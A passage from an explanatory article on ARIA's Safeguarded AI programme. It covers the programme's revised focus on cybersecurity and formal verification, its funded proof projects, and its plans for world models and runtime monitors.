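The programme's aims changed too. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where formal methods have already had some success. In an earlier American programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*,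 the agency is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Modelling the world is still part of the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Its researchers are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann also wants monitors that run alongside a system and check whether new observations still fit the model. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.
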